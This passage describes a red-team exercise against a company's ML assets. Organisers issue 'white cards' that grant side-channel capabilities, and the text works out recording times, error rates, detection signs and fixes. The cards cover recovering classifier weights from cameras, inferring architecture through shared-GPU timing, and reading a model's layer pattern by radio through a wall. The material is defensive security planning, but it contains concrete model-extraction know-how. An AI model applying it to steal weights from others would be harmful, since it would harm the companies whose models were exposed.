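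The engagement lasts four weeks. Brackwater's head of security organises it with an outside expert on side channels, and only these two can issue cards. The red team may borrow cameras, inspect the company's own systems and walk wherever visitors can. It may not record emissions or run timing programs on a GPU that other customers are using.

### Weights from a borrowed camera

The organisers first work out which weights are secret. The classifier is a variant of EfficientNet-B0, which expects colour images with three channels. A thermal image has only one, so Brackwater replaced the first layer with 32 new kernels of 3×3 weights. It also trained a new last layer, which turns 1,280 numbers into scores for six kinds of fault. The other layers kept their public weights, so the number of secret weights is

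32 × 9 + 1,280 × 6 = 288 + 7,680 = 7,968

out of about four million. As with LoRA, building on a public model leaves the attacker much less to recover.

Developers do hand such devices to outsiders. In *How to secure code and model weights on external access*, a developer posting as deepd asked Nvidia's forum how to protect a model on a Jetson Orin that other people would evaluate. One reply asked whether deepd had tried encrypting the disk. Nvidia's *Disk Encryption* describes this feature, which is also available for the Orin Nano. If it is off, an attacker can copy the model file and has no reason to measure emissions. The red team therefore inspects 12 cameras that are ready to ship and finds three without disk encryption. An attacker could copy all 7,968 weights from any of those three, so the card makes sense only for the other nine.

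Two published attacks support the card. In Kraken, Horvath and colleagues recovered a first layer of the same size, with eight-bit weights, on the same type of board. BarraCUDA recovered first-layer weights from a single-channel EfficientNet-B0 on that board, but the weights were random. The simulation by Qaiss and colleagues suggests that trained weights can be much harder to recover. The organisers therefore label the capability "extrapolated" and assume that a tenth of the weights are recovered incorrectly.

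| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Issued | Day 4, 14:00, after the red team had borrowed a camera |
| Title | First-layer weights recovered from a camera |
| Access | Opened camera in the attacker's workshop; attacker knows the public model, has a second camera to practise on and can feed in chosen images |
| Time | 3 to 25 hours of recording; two days of processing; two months of preparation (assumed) |
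| Secret gained | The 288 weights of the first layer; nothing from the last layer |
| Error rate | 29 weights wrong (assumed) |
| Evidence | Extrapolated from Kraken and BarraCUDA |

### From traces to hours

The recording time on the card is the number of traces divided by the number of model runs per second. At ten runs per second, 100,000 traces take 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. The table shows the same calculation for other published figures.

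| Traces | What they were enough for, or used for | Recording time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Kraken's fastest example, a single weight | 17 minutes |
| 100,000 | Average weight, Kraken's lower figure | 2.8 hours |
| 300,000 | Average weight, Kraken's higher figure | 8.3 hours |
| 500,000 | A weight in BarraCUDA when the GPU processed 16 images at once | 13.9 hours |
| 2 million | Kraken's test on a language model from a metre away | 55.6 hours |

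These times cover only the recording, which can take longer. Kraken needed inputs chosen to isolate one weight in each group of four. If each of the nine positions in a kernel needs its own set of 100,000 traces, recording takes 25 hours.

The attacker then has to process the traces. Horvath and colleagues spent a day aligning their BarraCUDA traces from this board and about five minutes calculating each eight-bit weight. At that rate, 288 weights would take another 24 hours on one graphics card. Before any of this, the attacker has to work out how the software orders its sums and practise on a second camera.

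The attacker needs the camera only while recording, so the Brackwater staff who track loans should plan for 3 to 25 hours. The attacker then has to process the recordings and has the weights two to three days after starting to record, so anyone planning a response should use that figure.

### What 288 weights are worth

On paper, the red team combines the granted layer with the public ones and considers how to recover the last layer. At five minutes per weight, recovering its 7,680 weights would take 640 hours, or about 27 days. The team rejects this route because the layer is at the end of a deep network, where the attack would likely need far more traces.

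A competitor could instead train a new last layer, which requires labelled thermal images of faulty switchboards. Anyone with enough of these images could probably train the first layer too, so the stolen weights would save little work. The organisers rate the impact at 2 out of 5. They would rate the loss of the model file from an unencrypted camera at 4, because the file contains both secret layers.

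Brackwater could notice the attack from the number of images a camera processes. A factory camera analyses one image every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day, so 100,000 images in under three hours are more than eleven days' worth. An attacker could hide this by keeping the camera offline, but then its daily status reports would stop. The red team tests whether Brackwater notices either sign by sending 100,000 harmless images to the borrowed camera and later unplugging it.

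The first fix is to turn on disk encryption in every camera. The second is to limit the camera to one image every ten seconds, which lengthens the recording from 2.8 hours to 11.6 days, or from 25 hours to 104 days. Shielding wouldn't help much, because the attacker can open the camera. The BarraCUDA paper suggests starting each sum from the layer's bias instead of zero, so the attacker must guess the bias and the first weight together. This doesn't work for Brackwater's eight-bit weights, because the bias is in a different number format.

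To retest, the red team inspects another 12 cameras and again tries to send 100,000 images. Neither fix changes the chip's signal, so a leakage assessment would not help. It would become useful if Brackwater later shuffled the order of the multiplications. Engineers could then compare traces for a fixed and a random value of one weight, before and after the change. BarraCUDA detected such a leak on the older Jetson Nano with 30,000 traces. Collecting that many would take 50 minutes at ten runs per second, plus the time to load each new value.

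### A neighbour on the rented GPU

Time slicing is a standard option in the cloud. AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* calls it the simplest way to share a GPU and says it works on every type of Nvidia GPU machine AWS rents out. Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* lists it alongside MIG and MPS. Nvidia's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* warns that time slicing, unlike MIG, does not isolate the memory of programs sharing a GPU.

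These guides are for operators who divide up GPUs in their own cluster, where neighbouring programs may all belong to the same company. A card about a hostile neighbour is credible only if the provider puts different customers on the same GPU. The organisers ask Brackwater's provider, a small firm, and it confirms that several customers take turns on each GPU.

The card grants what TIMESLICE-SANDWICH could reveal about a neighbour's training run.

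| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Issued | Day 9, 10:00 |
| Title | Architecture identified by a neighbour on a shared GPU |
| Access | Ordinary program on the same GPU, without administrator rights |
| Time | One pass through 4,000 training images; one month of preparation (assumed) |
| Secret gained | One name from a list of 20 published image classifiers; no weights or images |
| Error rate | One identification in three wrong |
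| Evidence | Extrapolated, because the published tests used consumer cards rather than a cloud service |

The one-third error rate comes from the tests in which Kim and colleagues changed the number of other programs on the GPU after preparing the attack. The organisers apply it by rolling a die. The red team gets the right name on a 1 to 4 and a random other name from the list on a 5 or 6. The organisers roll a 5, so the card reads VGG-16, although Brackwater is training a ResNet-50.

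A real attacker could repeat the measurement, because training goes through the images many times. If each attempt were right 68% of the time and the errors were independent, at least three out of five attempts would be right 81% of the time. But if the errors occur because the GPU is busier than the attacker prepared for, repeated measurements may give the same wrong name.

The red team plans to train a substitute VGG-16 and use it to design images that fool Brackwater's classifier. In the ModelSpy experiments by Xiao and colleagues, images designed on a VGG fooled a ResNet-34 49% of the time, compared with 68% for images designed on another ResNet-34. Getting the architecture's name wrong would therefore weaken the attack but not make it useless. The organisers still rate the card's impact at 1, because all 20 designs are public and Brackwater's advantage comes from its thermal images.

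Brackwater could notice only that its training runs more slowly than usual. The provider can also see the attack's jobs, which are nearly empty, equal in length and run one after another. If each measurement takes 4.5 milliseconds, the attack runs about 220 jobs per second, which is unusual for a program that does no useful work. Detectors that look for heavy cache use would miss the attack because its jobs hardly touch the cache.

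The cheapest fix is to ask the provider for time slices of equal length. Kim and colleagues expect that a provider can do this by giving every customer the same number of shares in a GPU through Nvidia's cluster management software. MIG would also stop this attack, but Gu and colleagues found another way to spy across MIG partitions. When a program on an H100 starts a new piece of work, the GPU issues a command that keeps memory operations in order and slows certain memory reads in the other partitions. A neighbour could time these reads to tell which language model was running and estimate how many tokens it read and wrote. Brackwater would not be completely isolated even on its own GPU, because Song and colleagues estimated the length of a model's answers from a different GPU in the same server.

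For the retest, the provider reserves one GPU for Brackwater, so the measurement cannot capture other customers' work. Brackwater runs the timing loop next to each of two test jobs of its own, one with a millisecond more work per slice than the other. Before the fix, the loop takes about a millisecond longer next to the larger job. If the fix has made the slices equal, the difference disappears.

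### Outside the server room

Brackwater trains its language model on a cluster of hundreds of data-centre GPUs, and nobody has shown that an attacker can recover a model's architecture from such a cluster with an antenna. But the room that houses the cluster also contains a workstation with one RTX 3060 Ti, on which engineers test a small, 12-layer version of the model. A public corridor runs behind a concrete wall, five metres from the workstation.

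ModelSpy worked at five metres and through concrete, but Xiao and colleagues tested the two conditions separately. The organisers assume the two losses in accuracy can be added together. ModelSpy got 81.7% of the layer settings right at five metres, and subtracting the 2.7 percentage points lost through the wall leaves 79%. The same calculation gives about 86% for layer types.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
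| Issued | Day 15, 11:00, after a red-team member had walked the length of the corridor |
| Title | Architecture of the small test model recovered by radio |
| Access | Corridor five metres away, behind concrete; receiver in a backpack; attacker knows the type of graphics card |
| Time | Less than a second of recording; three months of preparation (assumed) |
| Secret gained | Type, order and settings of the 12 layers; no weights, and nothing from the training cluster |
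| Error rate | About 14% of the recording assigned to the wrong type of layer; about 21% of settings wrong |
| Evidence | Extrapolated from ModelSpy |

The organisers include one error that is the same in every layer, giving the width as 1,024 instead of 768. If all the errors were random, the exercise would be too easy, because the 12 layers are identical and the team could compare them and correct any that differed from the rest. A real attacker could also correct random errors this way, but not a setting that the system misread every time.

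A transformer layer of width d has about 12d² weights, so the team estimates

12 × 12 × 1,024² ≈ 151 million weights

when the true number is about 85 million. It can't tell how much larger the full model is, because the card doesn't reveal how Brackwater scaled it down. A competitor would learn the general design but neither the size of the full model nor its training data. The organisers rate the impact at 2.

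The recording leaves no trace, so staff can detect the attack only by noticing the attacker. Xiao and colleagues describe an attacker who poses as maintenance staff and walks along a corridor outside an AI company's office. To copy this, a red team member wears a work jacket and carries an empty backpack. Nobody stops the team member on the first two walks, but an engineer asks to see a pass on the third.

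Moving the workstation 15 metres from the corridor is the cheapest fix. It cuts the signal's power to a ninth, or by about 10 decibels, and puts the workstation well outside the published attack's six-metre range. This may not stop an attacker with a larger antenna, so if engineers use the workstation for more valuable models, a shielded rack would be safer. The retest is another walk and a check that the workstation is still in its new place. If Brackwater buys the rack, a specialist should also measure how much it weakens a test signal in the corridor.

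### Eight GPUs, or weights that are already public

The corridor finding changes if the engineers run a 48-layer version of the model on eight GPUs. If each GPU handles six layers, their signals overlap, and even an attacker who isolated one GPU would see only an eighth of the layers. Brackwater could also split every layer across all eight GPUs. Each GPU would then compute only part of each layer, so the attacker might underestimate the layer's size. The evidence entry changes from "extrapolated" to "assumed", and the recommendation changes from moving the machine to analysing the risk further.

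Spreading a training run over eight rented GPUs would have less effect on the co-tenant card. Each GPU schedules its programs separately, so Kim and colleagues expect the attack to work on any one of them. But the GPUs regularly wait for each other's results, which would change the pattern of time slices. The attacker would have to prepare on a similar group of GPUs, and the organisers would have to allow for more errors.

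If Brackwater had shipped the open model unchanged, the camera card would grant nothing, because an attacker could already download every weight. The impact would fall from 2 to 1. Disk encryption would still be worthwhile if the cameras store customers' images. Similarly, if the company published its language model, the corridor card would reveal only which public model the workstation was running.

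### A card that grants too much

In week three, a manager who has read about ModelSpy and Kraken proposes a fourth card for the training cluster. The organisers reject it and write a corrected version.

| Field | Proposed card | Corrected card |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Frontier model stolen by radio | Layer pattern of the language model recovered by radio |
| Access | Corridor | Corridor, behind concrete; attacker can separate the signals of many GPUs |
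| Time | Ten minutes | Ten minutes of recording; a year of preparation |
| Secret gained | All weights | Type and order of the layers; no weights |
| Error rate | None | At least 14% of the recording assigned to the wrong type of layer |
| Evidence | Demonstrated | Assumed |

The proposed card combines the results of two different attacks. ModelSpy worked through walls but recovered no weights. Kraken was tested on a language model from a metre away from a single desktop GPU, and correctly identified only one weight.

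The attack would also take far too long. At ten runs per second, ten minutes of recording yields 6,000 traces. Kraken's test used 2 million, which would take 56 hours to record at that rate. If the model has 100 billion weights and each takes five minutes to calculate, as in BarraCUDA, one graphics card would need about 950,000 years to calculate them all, and 10,000 cards would need about 95 years.

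Kraken's recordings clearly showed how many tokens the model had generated, because each token requires a separate run through the network. A white card could credibly grant the red team that number if the target were a single desktop GPU nearby.

The manager really wants to know what Brackwater would do if someone stole all the weights. The company can test this with a card that grants a stolen storage key or an administrator's password. Either could give a real attacker the complete file, and the team could then check whether anyone notices the download.

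### One finding from the final report

The red team writes a separate finding for each card and labels the basis of every statement. Its finding on the camera reads as follows.

**Finding 1: A borrowed camera could give away part or all of the fault classifier**

| Basis | Statement |
|---|---|
| Measured | Three of 12 cameras ready to ship had no disk encryption. A borrowed camera processed 100,000 images in 2 hours 47 minutes, and nobody at Brackwater reacted. After we unplugged it, nine days passed before anyone asked about it. |
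| Granted | On day 4, the organisers gave us the 288 weights of the first layer, 29 of them wrong. We did not record the camera's emissions and do not know how much they reveal. |
| Inferred | From an unencrypted camera, an attacker could copy the whole model. From an encrypted one, a well-prepared attacker might recover the first layer in two to three days, judging by published attacks on the same type of board. That layer alone would save a competitor little work. |
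| Recommended | Encrypt every camera before it ships. Limit cameras to one image every ten seconds, and call the customer when one has been offline for a day. Do not buy shielding for the cameras on the strength of this test. |
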